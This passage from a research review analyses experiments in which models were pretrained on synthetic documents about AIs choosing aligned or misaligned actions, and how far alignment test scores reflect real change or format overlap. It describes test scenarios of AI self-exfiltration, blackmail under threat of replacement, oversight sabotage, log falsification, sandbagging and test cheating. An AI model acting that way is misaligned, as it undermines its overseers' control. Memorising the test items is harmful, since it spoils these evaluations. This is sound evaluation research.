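These gains don't require leaked test questions. Mizrahi and colleagues got an average score of 62.3 when they targeted the benchmarks' training questions and 62.4 when they targeted the test questions. Removing documents that shared word sequences with the test changed the average by 0.2 points, and even the best-matching web pages were only moderately similar to the questions. The model became better fitted to the kind of text in the benchmarks, which would also raise its score on held-out questions from the same benchmarks.

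When the 39 other benchmarks were the targets, the model still averaged 65.0 on the ten standard ones, slightly higher than with the general filter. Targeting a wide range of tests seems to select text that also helps on tests outside that range.

Rewritten web data raises the same difficulty and is closer to synthetic documents. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used small language models to rewrite web pages as tables, FAQs, maths problems and tutorials. They then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on an even mixture of rewritten and original text. Compared with a standard web corpus, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, by 18.7 points, and the FAQ format raised the ARC score by 7.9. But models trained on the rewritten formats scored lower than those trained on the web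 corpus on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday reasoning.

Niklaus and colleagues warn that one must separate the general quality of pretraining data from "benchmark-format alignment". Their own prompt for the table format, for example, also asks for a question about the table and its answer, which is close to what SQuAD tests. Training on question-and-answer pairs may teach a model facts better, or it may give the model better practice at answering questions about them, and either would produce these scores. The researchers did not run an experiment to separate the two effects. Their contamination check looks for shared word sequences, so it can rule out little besides copied questions. Scoring the same models on the same questions in a second format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with ARC, would have been more informative.

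### Right answers and approved answers

Practice with multiple-choice questions helps a model show what it knows but does not supply facts it lacks, so its knowledge still limits its score. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, older models without this practice began to beat chance on MMLU at about 10²² operations of pretraining. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly the computation used to pretrain a model with 410 million parameters. Smaller models stayed at chance however much they practised.

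Many disposition questions have no such ceiling. In the questions by Tice and colleagues, the approved answer is easy to recognise, and a single rule about which option to pick would answer most of them. A model that has learned which kind of option to pick can therefore gain much more on a disposition test than a model that has learned the lettered-option format can gain on MMLU. The difference is one of degree, since the MuSR puzzles evidently also shared something that a model could learn from half of them.

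This limits the correction's use in tests of disposition. Suppose a team compared a model trained on documents about honest AIs with one trained on other text, after giving both the same practice on honesty dilemmas with the answers marked. Both would learn the approved answers, and the practice would remove the difference the team meant to measure. Tice and colleagues gave every model neutral practice with lettered options, which avoids this problem but equalises only familiarity with the answer format. A model that had read thousands of stories about an AI choosing between two actions would still have an advantage, which would look like a better disposition.

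The effect sizes don't carry over to tests of dispositions either. Yang and colleagues and Spiesberger and colleagues trained on questions with their solutions, whereas a synthetic document usually describes conduct that the model must then apply to itself. A 20-point gain on MuSR therefore can't be used to estimate how much documents about honesty will inflate scores on a test of honesty.

Training and test tasks need some overlap, but not so much that the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents learn from experience with business tasks, is designed to control this overlap. An agent that has seen the test procedure in training may improve merely by reusing a template. But if the tasks have nothing in common, a lack of improvement is uninformative because the agent had nothing to transfer. *GDPevo* therefore spreads simple rules over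 five training tasks and recombines them in five new ones. Its designers decided beforehand which parts should transfer and which should change. A study of dispositions needs the same decision about scenarios and frames before anyone writes the documents.

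## Held-out questions in a controlled pretraining experiment

Tice and colleagues held out scenarios but not frames, so the held-out questions have the same two-option format as the rest. Their experiment therefore gives a direct estimate of *m*, the part of a shift tied to the scenarios, but far less information about *h*, the part tied to the frame.

The paper describes its work as the first controlled study of how text about AI systems affects a model's alignment. The models share an architecture and most of their training text, and are evaluated on the same test. They differ mainly in the text about AI that they were trained on.

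### The models

The base-model results cover eleven models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The standard training run starts with 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining on longer web documents, other curated text and the billion tokens of multiple-choice practice that every model received.

The researchers trained the baseline model on this text unfiltered. For a second model, they used a keyword filter to remove most writing about AI. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, which they replaced with other text from the same corpus. The filter was deliberately broad, so it also removed a good deal of text that doesn't discuss dangerous AI. For example, it removed a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a networking course, because a guest mentions "genocidal conflict" with a rival species.

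The other nine models trained on synthetic documents, in which an AI takes either the aligned or the misaligned action. The researchers added the documents in one of three ways:

- **Throughout:** documents made up about 1% of the text in both stages, or somewhat over 5 billion tokens.
- **Midtraining only:** about 500 million tokens of documents, spread over the 50 billion tokens of midtraining.
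- **Continued pretraining:** the finished model trained on another billion tokens, half of them documents and half replayed from midtraining.

They tried aligned documents in all three ways on both the ordinary and the filtered corpus, and misaligned documents in all three ways on the ordinary corpus only.

The models given continued pretraining allow the cleanest comparison because they start from the finished baseline and add only a billion tokens of training, or about 240 updates at 4.2 million tokens each. A model trained on the documents throughout comes from a separate run with its data in a different order, which could account for some of its difference from the baseline.

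The design has no control model trained on an extra billion tokens of neutral text, so comparisons with the baseline mix the effect of the documents with the effect of more training. Comparing the two continued-pretraining models with each other partly avoids this problem, because they differ only in how the AIs in their documents behave.

### From a test question to a training document

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from existing texts on AI risk. It based the 2,671 questions in the Articles set on 136 texts: posts from the blogs of Anthropic and Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, podcast transcripts, and the scenario *AI 2027*. It based the 1,503 questions in the Textbook set on the ten chapters of Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The researchers asked for misaligned options that look useful to the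 AI but that a careful reader would clearly recognise as misaligned.

The researchers used only the Articles questions to fill in the document template. A question's scenario became the situation, one option became the action the AI took, and the other became the action it did not take. The question's tags, such as "deception" or "power-seeking", became the topics. The template also specified a type of text, such as a lecture transcript, a news article or a film summary. The writing model had to explain the choice, discuss how the AI's preferences and propensities affected it, and make clear that the AI itself had decided. To produce misaligned documents, the researchers swapped the two options and left the rest of the template unchanged.

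A typical document therefore restates a test question, paraphrases both answers and names the one the AI chose. The ban on quoting the options stops a model from scoring well by recalling their exact wording, but the documents still link each situation to an answer. The results on rewritten benchmark questions in the previous section show how much learning such a link can raise a model's score.

Some of the printed documents also follow the test's layout. In a lecture transcript about an AI that a foreign government has offered computing power, the lecturer sets out two courses of action, labelled "(a)" and "(b)". A paper about an AI that reviews code includes the claim that the AI never considered a certain motive "as suggested in the alternative action", a phrase that makes sense only to somebody who has seen the template. Other documents follow the layout less closely. In a passage from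 a science fiction thriller, which has no list of options, an escaped AI considers seizing control, then decides to examine its own goals first.

Even the small version has many documents per question. OpenAI later trained on 230,000 of these documents, totaling about 340 million tokens, or roughly 1,500 tokens each. At that length, 500 million tokens would be about 340,000 documents, or about 125 for every Articles question.

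### Results on the two sets of questions

The table shows how often the baseline, the filtered model and the six models with documents on the ordinary corpus chose the misaligned option.

| Training | Articles (documents exist) | Textbook (no documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 6.0% | 4.3% |
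| Aligned documents in continued pretraining | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| Misaligned documents in continued pretraining | 73.5% | 67.9% |

A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the baseline favored the aligned options only mildly. Its score could have risen or fallen substantially.

The study's best-known result, a fall in misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, comes from the model trained on aligned documents throughout. Continued pretraining brought the rate below 1% with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. The difference was even larger with misaligned documents. Spreading 5 billion tokens over the whole run raised the rate on Articles by 6 points, while adding 500 million at the end raised it by 29.

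Timing and concentration both changed between these models, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The documents made up half the tokens in continued pretraining, compared with 1% in the other two versions. They were also the last thing the model trained on before the test. Either difference could make a pattern in the documents unusually strong when the model was tested, whether that pattern is a general expectation about AI behaviour or a way of completing two-option dilemmas.

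Tice and colleagues found no clear explanation for the weak effect of misaligned documents throughout pretraining, and no obvious error in their set-up. They tested checkpoints every 2,000 updates during midtraining. This model's rate of misaligned choices dropped substantially in the first 2,000 updates, although the share of misaligned documents in its training text had not changed. The models also first encounter the multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so the earlier, higher rate may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the format.

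The checkpoints suggest that less text might be enough. Most models reached their final rate fairly early in midtraining, where 2,000 updates contain only about 84 million tokens of documents.

### How much of the shift depends on the scenarios

The quantity *m* is the shift on Articles questions minus the shift on Textbook questions. The next table gives the change in misaligned choices from the baseline, in percentage points and log-odds. The log-odds come from the published averages, so they probably understate the typical shift on a single question.

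| Training | Articles, points | Textbook, points | Articles, log-odds | Textbook, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about AI filtered out | −13.8 | −17.9 | −0.59 | −0.86 |
| Aligned, throughout | −35.5 | −33.7 | −2.08 | −2.35 |
| Aligned, midtraining | −38.7 | −35.3 | −2.54 | −2.68 |
| Aligned, continued pretraining | −43.8 | −39.0 | −4.49 | −4.69 |
| Misaligned, throughout | +6.1 | +0.5 | +0.24 | +0.02 |
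| Misaligned, midtraining | +22.5 | +20.2 | +0.93 | +0.82 |
| Misaligned, continued pretraining | +28.8 | +28.3 | +1.23 | +1.17 |

Continued pretraining with misaligned documents produced a shift of 28.8 points on questions that had corresponding documents and 28.3 points on questions that did not. Only this half-point difference, under 2% of the total shift, is tied to the scenarios in the documents. A team that followed this recipe and tested only on the source questions would have slightly overstated the shift on new questions in the same format.

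When misaligned documents were included throughout pretraining, the pattern reversed. The shift was 6.1 points on Articles and 0.5 on Textbook, so 5.6 points, over nine tenths of the Articles shift, appeared only on questions with corresponding documents. Judging by these figures, the model learned what happens in particular scenarios and almost nothing that carried over to others.

A plausible reason for the contrast is that the longer run included many more documents about each question, spread among a hundred times as much unrelated text, which could favour learning individual cases over a general rule. However, this doesn't explain why the effect of the aligned documents, which were spread out in the same way, carried over almost completely to the Textbook questions.

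### Floor effects

Continued pretraining on the aligned documents eliminated 98.0% of misaligned choices on Articles and 98.5% on Textbook. In log-odds, the drop was slightly larger on Textbook. In percentage points, the rate of misaligned choices fell by 43.8 on Articles and 39.0 on Textbook. That gap of nearly 5 points is a misleading measure of an item effect, because the Textbook rate started at 39.6% and could not have fallen by more than that.

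That small reversal means little, because log-odds are very sensitive when rates are near zero. The published rates are rounded to three decimals, which alone leaves each of these two log-odds uncertain by up to about 0.1 in either direction. The figures suggest that any item effect was too small to detect on a test with so few misaligned answers left.

The floor also hides differences between training methods. A base model with 6.9 billion parameters scored about as well on this test as GPT-5.2 did when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest. Their similar scores don't mean that the two are equally trustworthy, because the test has no more questions that could tell them apart. A further improvement, or a further gain from overlap, would not change the score.

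Misaligned documents avoid the problem because they moved the rates through the middle of the scale, so 28.8 and 28.3 are the most informative pair in the table. Comparing the two continued-pretraining models directly is a useful check on that pair. They differ by 5.7 in log-odds on Articles and by 5.9 on Textbook. Again, nothing points to an item effect, and the extra billion tokens can't explain the difference between these models because both had them.

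### What the error bars leave out

Tice and colleagues report a standard error for each rate, calculated across the eight versions of the prompt. These errors are 2 points for the baseline on both sets and mostly 1 or 2 points for the models trained with misaligned documents. They measure how much a rate depends on the wording of the prompt, not how much it would change if the researchers trained the model again.

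Each rate comes from a single training run because of the cost. The researchers cite other work in which language models trained with different random seeds developed similarly, and they checked that rates were stable across checkpoints. This is reasonable support for the large shifts. Aligned documents lowered the rate in all six models trained on them, by far more than wording or luck would produce. But the estimates of *m* are much more fragile because they are differences between differences.

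Treating the published errors as independent gives a rough idea. For misaligned documents in continued pretraining, the item effect is 0.5 points with a standard error of about 3.6. For misaligned documents throughout pretraining, it is 5.6 points with a standard error of about 3.2. So the first is compatible with an item effect of several points, and the second, at 1.8 standard errors, is compatible with none. The two estimates are not even clearly different from each other. (The independence assumption probably makes these errors too large, because a wording that favours one answer tends to do so in every model. Leaving out the variation between training runs makes them too small.)

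The filtered model provides a second comparison. It trained on no synthetic documents, so item overlap with them cannot have affected it, but its rate still fell by 4.1 points more on Textbook than on Articles. The two sets of questions evidently respond somewhat differently to the same change in training, for reasons unrelated to the synthetic documents. A difference of 5.6 points in the other direction is only slightly larger, and in log-odds it is slightly smaller (0.22 against 0.27).

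It is therefore safer to say that misaligned documents throughout pretraining had a weak effect, possibly limited to the scenarios they covered, than to cite this model as proof of memorisation. The near-equality in continued pretraining is better supported. Even at the upper end of its error, the item effect would be 7 or 8 points, about a quarter of the shift. The midtraining result is similar, with a gap of 2.3 points out of 22.5. OpenAI also found smaller differences on the Textbook questions when it repeated the test on a larger model, though only after further training for reasoning.

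A team can get a more precise estimate without writing more questions by generating documents for a random half of the questions in one training run and for the other half in a second run. Each question then serves as its own control, so differences between the two halves cancel.

### What the Textbook questions cannot show

The small item effect shows that the shifts didn't occur simply because the models remembered which action goes with which scenario. The comparison cannot show how much of the remaining shift is due to *g* and how much to *h*, because both sets share a frame.

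The two sets draw on different source texts but are alike in nearly every other way. They have the same author and prompt format. Questions in both put the model in a position where it could gain something by evading human control, and they typically end with "What do you do?"

The scenarios overlap as well. The researchers separated the questions by source, and a textbook on AI safety naturally discusses the same dangers as blog posts on AI safety. Readers who compare the printed examples should know that the two lists seem to carry each other's captions. The list captioned as coming from the textbook quotes passages about Anthropic's own experiments and remarks from podcast conversations, while the list captioned as coming from articles quotes passages on Asimov's laws and on adding "nines" of reliability. With the captions exchanged, several questions turn out to have close relatives on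 the other side:

| Articles question | Textbook question | Aligned option in both |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that monitors a more capable system sees that its outputs are slowly shifting what overseers will accept. | An AI that monitors another system sees subtle signs that it may be deceptive. | Alert the human overseers |
| An AI finds a vulnerability that would let it copy its weights to an outside server. | An AI finds a path through several safety defences that would let it exceed its permitted actions. | Report the weakness and don't use it |
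| An AI could alter its training data to make itself more autonomous. | An AI could alter its reward signals to favour defecting against other AI systems. | Leave the decision to humans |

Learning to answer the left-hand question in each row might well be enough to answer the right-hand one, which would make the two semantic duplicates under the definition Spiesberger and colleagues use. To the extent that this is so, the Textbook questions do have documents, and the comparison underestimates *m*. It is hard to say by how much without searching for similar pairs across the two sets.

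Other Textbook questions resemble the documents less. In one, an unconscious patient needs a painful procedure to survive, and nobody is available to consent. The aligned option is to recommend the procedure under emergency protocols, and the misaligned option is to refuse because the rules forbid causing harm. Having learned only to choose whichever option defers to a human would not help a model pick the aligned option here.

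Questions that break the usual pattern could help narrow down what the models learned. After continued pretraining on aligned documents, 0.6% of choices on the Textbook questions were misaligned, equivalent to nine of the 1,503 questions. If many more than nine questions break the pattern, the model must have learned something richer than "tell a human", perhaps a real preference for good outcomes or a good sense of which option the question's writer would label as aligned. The researchers have released the test, so counting these questions would take an afternoon. The count would not distinguish between those two possibilities, because a model could use either one to answer any well-made question of this kind.

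The difference in size between the shifts in opposite directions counts somewhat against the view that the models learned only to complete the frame. If a model had learned only to choose the option that the AIs in its documents chose, misaligned documents should have worked about as well as aligned ones, since both sets came from the same template with the options exchanged. In continued pretraining, the aligned documents moved the log-odds by about 4.5 and the misaligned ones by only 1.2, so the content of the choice evidently made a difference. But the two sets of documents may not be exact opposites. One of the misaligned textbook chapters calls itself "a cautionary case study" and adds that it does not endorse the deception it describes. If the writing models often added such warnings, the misaligned documents were a less consistent guide to the answer, and even a model that had learned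 only to complete the frame would have shifted less after training on them.

The test's questions can detect a general change in a model. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished chat models on conversations with harmful medical, financial or sports advice, the models chose misaligned options substantially more often on these questions. The advice shares neither the test's scenarios nor its frame, so that rise belongs to *g*. This doesn't establish that the questions detected a general change after the document training, because overlap with the documents would have raised the score with or without one.

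### The personality tests

The base models also took TRAIT, a personality test for language models with about 8,000 multiple-choice questions. It covers the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. TRAIT comes closer to a held-out frame because a different research group wrote the questions, each has four options, and most of the situations are everyday ones. In one psychopathy question, somebody asks the AI whether it is all right to destroy another person's business in revenge. Two of the four replies suggest a peaceful alternative, and the other two suggest hacking and malicious rumours.

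The models barely differed on the Big Five personality traits. The researchers take this as a sign that documents about high-stakes AI behaviour have a fairly narrow effect on personality in general. The result is expected for extraversion, since a story about an AI that reports a security flaw contains no information about whether AI systems are outgoing. The small differences in conscientiousness and agreeableness are a little more surprising, because those traits are closer to the subject of the documents.

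Models with aligned documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than either the baseline or the models with misaligned documents. This is the best evidence in the base-model results that the documents' effect extended beyond questions the researchers wrote, but it is modest. TRAIT still uses lettered options and an open bracket, and the researchers again began the prompt by stating that the model is an AI. In the example, the better replies are also the obviously harmless ones, so a habit of picking the approved option would lower the psychopathy score without changing how the model treats people. Most of the differences between the models on these traits disappeared after post-training.

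According to a figure caption, a model trained on filtered text plus misaligned documents had the lowest scores of all on the dark traits, which does not fit the other results. It would mean that training on documents about deceptive, power-seeking AIs made a model appear less manipulative and less callous than training on documents about well-behaved ones. The caption is quite likely mislabelled, because no model with that combination appears among the eleven in the table of misalignment rates. If it should say "aligned documents", the result is consistent with the rest. If the label is correct, the personality test and the two-option questions give conflicting results about the effect of misaligned documents, and at least one of them measures that effect poorly.

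The filtered model did better than the baseline on the two-option questions but worse on TRAIT's dark traits, where its answers were close to random. Tice and colleagues suggest that its training data contained too little about AI systems for it to learn how one should behave. The two tests support opposite conclusions about whether filtering improved the model's character, so running only one of them would have been misleading.

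## Post-trained models and tests in other formats

The results so far come mostly from base models choosing between lettered options, which is far from how people use language models. If document training changes a disposition, the change should survive post-training and appear when the assistant writes free replies or works with tools. Tice and colleagues tested whether the change survives by post-training their models and asking them the same two-option questions again. OpenAI later tested both survival and transfer to other formats, using a larger model and three groups of tests, each less similar to the documents than the last.

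### Two-option questions after post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, which closely follows the recipe for Olmo 3. They fine-tuned each model on 2.15 million conversations about coding, maths, safety and other topics, about 4 billion tokens over two passes. They then applied preference optimisation with 270,000 pairs of replies.

The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option on the Articles questions, for which documents exist. "Plain instructions" means the prompt contained only the question and directions for answering it. The last column adds a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

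| Training | Base model | Post-trained, plain instructions | Post-trained, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned documents in continued pretraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
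| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned documents in continued pretraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

With plain instructions, the baseline chose misaligned actions 34.9% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model with aligned documents in continued pretraining and 45.7% for the model with misaligned documents. The gap between the last two was 72.6 percentage points before post-training and 30.5 after. In log-odds, it shrank from 5.7 to 1.5, so roughly a quarter of the effect remained. The shifts from the baseline in log-odds were nearly the same on the Textbook questions, which had no documents, so there is still no sign of an item effect.

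The aligned continued-pretraining model's score worsened from 0.9% to 15.2% after post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute such increases to a mismatch in subject, since the documents are about deception and power-seeking, while the safety conversations in post-training mostly concern toxic or dangerous requests. This mismatch explains why post-training might not help, but explains less clearly why it would do harm. Perhaps the base model's near-perfect score came partly from a learned tendency to complete two-option dilemmas, which faded over 4 billion tokens of other text. The test's format also changes after post-training, because the question is now presented as a user's message in a conversation, which most of the documents don't resemble. Because the model and the format changed together, these scores can't show how much each contributed.

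Base-model scores were a poor predictor of which recipe would produce the best assistant. Before post-training, the model with aligned documents in midtraining did better than the one with aligned documents throughout, but after post-training it did much worse. The model with misaligned documents throughout was above the baseline before post-training and 8 points below it afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help post-training target that behaviour, but misaligned documents added late in training did not have this benefit.

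A one-sentence system prompt identifying the model as an AI assistant raised the post-trained baseline's rate of misaligned choices from 34.9% to 41.0%. The same prompt barely changed the filtered model's rate, which went from 30.8% to 31.4%. This is some evidence about persona, because it is what one would expect if the baseline had learned negative expectations about AI systems from the web and the filtered model had not.

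These results show persistence within a single test format, because the post-trained models still chose between two written options. Their fine-tuning data included the multiple-choice questions from midtraining, rewritten as chat exchanges. Including these questions kept the comparison between models fair, but it may also have helped preserve whatever the models had learned about answering in that format.

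The personality questions are further from the documents in subject, and post-training removed most of the differences between models on them. The one notable exception was the aligned continued-pretraining model, which scored close to zero on psychopathy under every system prompt. Both tests use lettered options, so practice with letters can't explain why the differences lasted on the two-option questions but mostly vanished on the personality questions. A likelier explanation is that the two-option questions share the documents' subject and kind of choice.

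Olmo 3 7B, a released model of about the same size, also chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time with plain instructions. It is much more capable than the models in the experiment, scoring 86% on GSM8K school maths compared with 36% for the aligned continued-pretraining model. A stronger model with ordinary training can evidently reach the same score without the continued-pretraining documents.

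### Fine-tuning the finished assistants

Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant for an unrelated purpose, which can weaken its safety training. To test for this, Tice and colleagues trained their assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models generally made misaligned choices about as often as they had at the end of post-training.

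An early public version of the work reported a more dramatic result. After about 120 million tokens of similar fine-tuning, the baseline and the model trained on misaligned documents seemed to return to their base-model rates, while the model trained on aligned documents seemed to improve further. This would have been good evidence that the documents had changed something that post-training only covered up. The researchers withdrew the claim after a run with more data and a slightly different mix gave a negative result, and they concluded that the pattern had mostly been noise.

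The later result is weaker evidence of a lasting change than it may look. The models kept their rates regardless of which documents they had trained on, so this fine-tuning had little effect on their test results. Part of the fine-tuning also gave them more practice with the test's own format.

Harmful fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned the baseline, the filtered model and the two models with documents throughout, each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All four then showed emergent misalignment on open questions about other subjects, as judged by GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model with aligned documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Misalignment rates varied, but no model was consistently better protected than the others.

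The accompanying rise in misaligned choices on the two-option questions supports the test's validity. But the same experiment is some evidence against the idea that aligned documents make a model's character more robust, because a model that had scored 13.2% on the test was no safer than the others after training on bad advice.

The documents may have produced a real change that was too weak to withstand harmful fine-tuning. In the trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues, 190 million tokens of documents had clearly instilled a motive, but 164 contrary examples, or about 45,000 tokens, still overrode it. Failure to resist harmful fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the documents changed nothing.

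### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI repeated the document training on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. The model had finished ordinary pretraining, and OpenAI made three versions of it. The aligned version trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues (about 340 million tokens). The misaligned version trained on the same number of misaligned documents, and the baseline had no document training. OpenAI mixed no other text into the document training.

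All three versions then went through the same reasoning training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning problems with checkable answers. OpenAI left out safety training because it might have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The finished models did about equally well on difficult science questions and programming contests, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain any difference in alignment scores. In every alignment test, the model reasoned in writing before it answered or acted.

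On the original two-option questions, the aligned version scored best and the misaligned version worst, as expected. The differences were smaller on the Textbook questions. OpenAI plots its scores without tabulating them, but it describes the differences as smaller than those in the original study, which it summarises as about 75% aligned choices against 60%. That would put OpenAI's own gap under 15 points. In the current version of the original paper, the gap is wider, at about 85% against 54% for the post-trained continued-pretraining models. All three of OpenAI's models also scored much higher overall.

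OpenAI writes in its introduction that the harm done by the misaligned documents tends to disappear during reasoning training, even in settings close to the documents. In its more detailed account of the two-option questions, however, a clear difference remained between the aligned, misaligned and baseline versions. During reinforcement learning, the aligned version and the baseline stayed level or slipped slightly, while the misaligned version improved at first and then fell back.

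The second group of tests used chat. The table compares the aligned and misaligned versions on each.

| Chat test | What the model faces | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec compliance | Prompts aimed at particular clauses of OpenAI's published rules for its models | About equal |
| Production deception | Anonymised ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to bring out deceptive replies | About equal |
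| Alignment generalization benchmark | Hard trade-offs affecting people's welfare in twelve fields, such as health and law | Misaligned |
| Emergent misalignment | Prompts that may bring out harmful advice, invented facts, insecure code or talk of seeking power | About equal |
| Blackmail | A threat to replace the model, which could respond by blackmailing a person | Aligned |
| Oversight sabotage | A task in which removing safety checks would make a system more efficient | About equal |
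| Alignment questions | 150 questions about the model's own goals, behaviour and preferences | About equal |

Both versions did at least as well as the baseline on all seven tests, and substantially better on the Alignment generalization benchmark and Blackmail. So a model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving badly was, if anything, better behaved in chat than one trained on none.

The third group was agentic tests, in which the model takes actions during a task. One set came from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming. These tests measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. The aligned version did best of the three on Subagent Collusion and Log Falsification but worst on Long Document Verification.

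The other set consisted of impossible programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. Some required unachievable running times and others impossibly short programs. One group, adapted from an OpenAI interview question, required a classifier so accurate that the model would be tempted to train it on the test data. The three versions did not differ significantly when averaged over all the agentic tests.

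### Explaining the missing difference

OpenAI's most useful comparison is between different tests of the same finished models. The aligned and misaligned versions, which had the same number of training documents and the same reasoning training, answered two-option questions differently but showed no consistent difference on other tests. This rules out any explanation that applies equally to every test, such as the documents having had no lasting effect.

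In the three-term model, the difference between the two versions on the original questions includes *g*, *h* and *m*. On the chat and agentic tests, the difference should consist almost entirely of *g*, the general part. A small *g* and a larger *h* would produce the pattern that OpenAI found. The models would have learned what an AI does when a text presents it with two courses of action, but little of this would have carried over to a conversation or a programming task. This is the simplest explanation, and it fits how the documents were made.

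The tests also differ in subject. The documents are about AIs that could deceive their overseers, seek power or avoid correction. A question about a medical trade-off is far from them in both topic and format, and a model could become more honest with its overseers without giving better advice about health. The tests that share the documents' subject are a fairer measure. Among the chat tests, these are mainly Blackmail, Oversight sabotage and the Alignment questions, and only Blackmail favoured the aligned version. Apollo's tests are also close in subject, and their results were mixed, with some favouring the aligned version and others going against it. These results are still poor support for a general shift, but fewer tests bear on the question than the full list suggests.

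Some of the tests may also have been too small to show a modest difference. Suppose that the true rates of aligned answers are 90% and 85%. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points on all 4,174 two-option questions, so a researcher would almost certainly detect the difference. On 150 questions, the standard error is about 4 points, and a researcher would often miss it. A small shift across all formats could therefore appear to be limited to two-option questions. But if that were the whole explanation, most of the other tests should have leaned slightly towards the aligned version, whereas the clear differences went in both directions.

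#### Salience of the topic

OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment failures makes the subject more salient to the model, whether the AIs in the documents behave well or badly. The model might then learn good conduct more quickly during reinforcement learning. This would explain why both versions matched or beat the baseline in chat. In its response to the replication, the original team also favoured salience as the explanation for most of the effect.

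Salience can't explain the two-option results, though. If only the topic mattered, the misaligned version should have beaten the baseline on those questions too, but it scored lower. Both effects could be present, with the topic helping in chat and the documents' direction mattering mainly on questions framed the way the documents are.

The design also does not establish that the documents' topic caused the gains over the baseline. The baseline skipped the document training, so the other two versions were trained on 340 million more tokens. A fourth version trained on documents about another subject would have shown whether the gains came from training on documents about AI. OpenAI also mentions that the documents might have made the models better at recognising when they are being tested, in which case a higher score need not mean better behaviour.

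#### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI concludes that, on tests other than the original questions, additional reinforcement learning affected scores more than the documents did. Scores on every chat test except Blackmail improved as this training continued. Reinforcement learning may have erased an earlier difference between the aligned and misaligned versions, possibly only in some test formats. The training involves solving problems through long written reasoning, which is more like a chat or programming test than a choice between two actions. It could therefore overwrite a general tendency in formats similar to the training but leave intact a habit of answering two-option dilemmas a certain way.

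This can be checked by comparing the two versions on the chat tests at the start of reinforcement learning. If they differed then but not later, that would mean the training had erased the difference. If they never differed, the documents' influence had never extended to chat. The original team noted that the documents helped in chat especially during the early steps, but it also reported that misaligned documents helped as much as aligned ones in most settings. The benefit that faded was therefore probably one that both kinds of document gave.

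Baines and colleagues have more direct evidence that the method of later training matters. They trained a Gemma 4 base model on documents about their charter and added the resulting change in weights to the released chat version. They then trained it on assignments where the charter and the most profitable choice agreed, and tested it on cases where the two conflicted. After supervised fine-tuning, the documents increased how often the model followed the charter by 34%. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the model followed the charter only 8% more than a control model, and both mostly chose profit.

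When the model was allowed to reason first, it followed the charter moderately more often before reinforcement learning, and that advantage shrank slightly over 256 steps. Its reasoning often cited the charter, sometimes word for word, but it then picked the profitable crew anyway. The model had retained the content of the documents without consistently acting on it, and a similar gap could account for some of OpenAI's results. Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

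Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained on stories about AIs behaving admirably and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. This training cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in a test where the model works with tools. They also report that the improvement from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning. The stories were not about blackmail and looked nothing like the test, so frame overlap is unlikely to explain the gain. OpenAI's negative result therefore applies to one set of documents, written from two-option questions, and shouldn't be generalized to all document training.

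#### Ceilings, amounts and replay

High scores can hide differences, because a model that already behaves well has little room to improve. OpenAI's models scored much higher than the original ones on the two-option questions, which may be one reason the gap there was smaller, though it did not disappear. On the Alignment generalization benchmark and Blackmail, both document-trained versions did much better than the baseline. There was therefore room to improve, so a ceiling effect can't explain why the aligned version lacked a consistent lead.

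OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Tice and colleagues used 500 million on a model that was probably much smaller. But 340 million tokens were enough to separate the versions on two-option questions, and Baines and colleagues needed only 190 million to steer a model with 110 billion parameters, provided that nothing in later training conflicted with the documents. More text might produce a larger general effect, but there is no particular reason to expect it to close the gap between frames, and it could just as well strengthen the habit tied to the documents.

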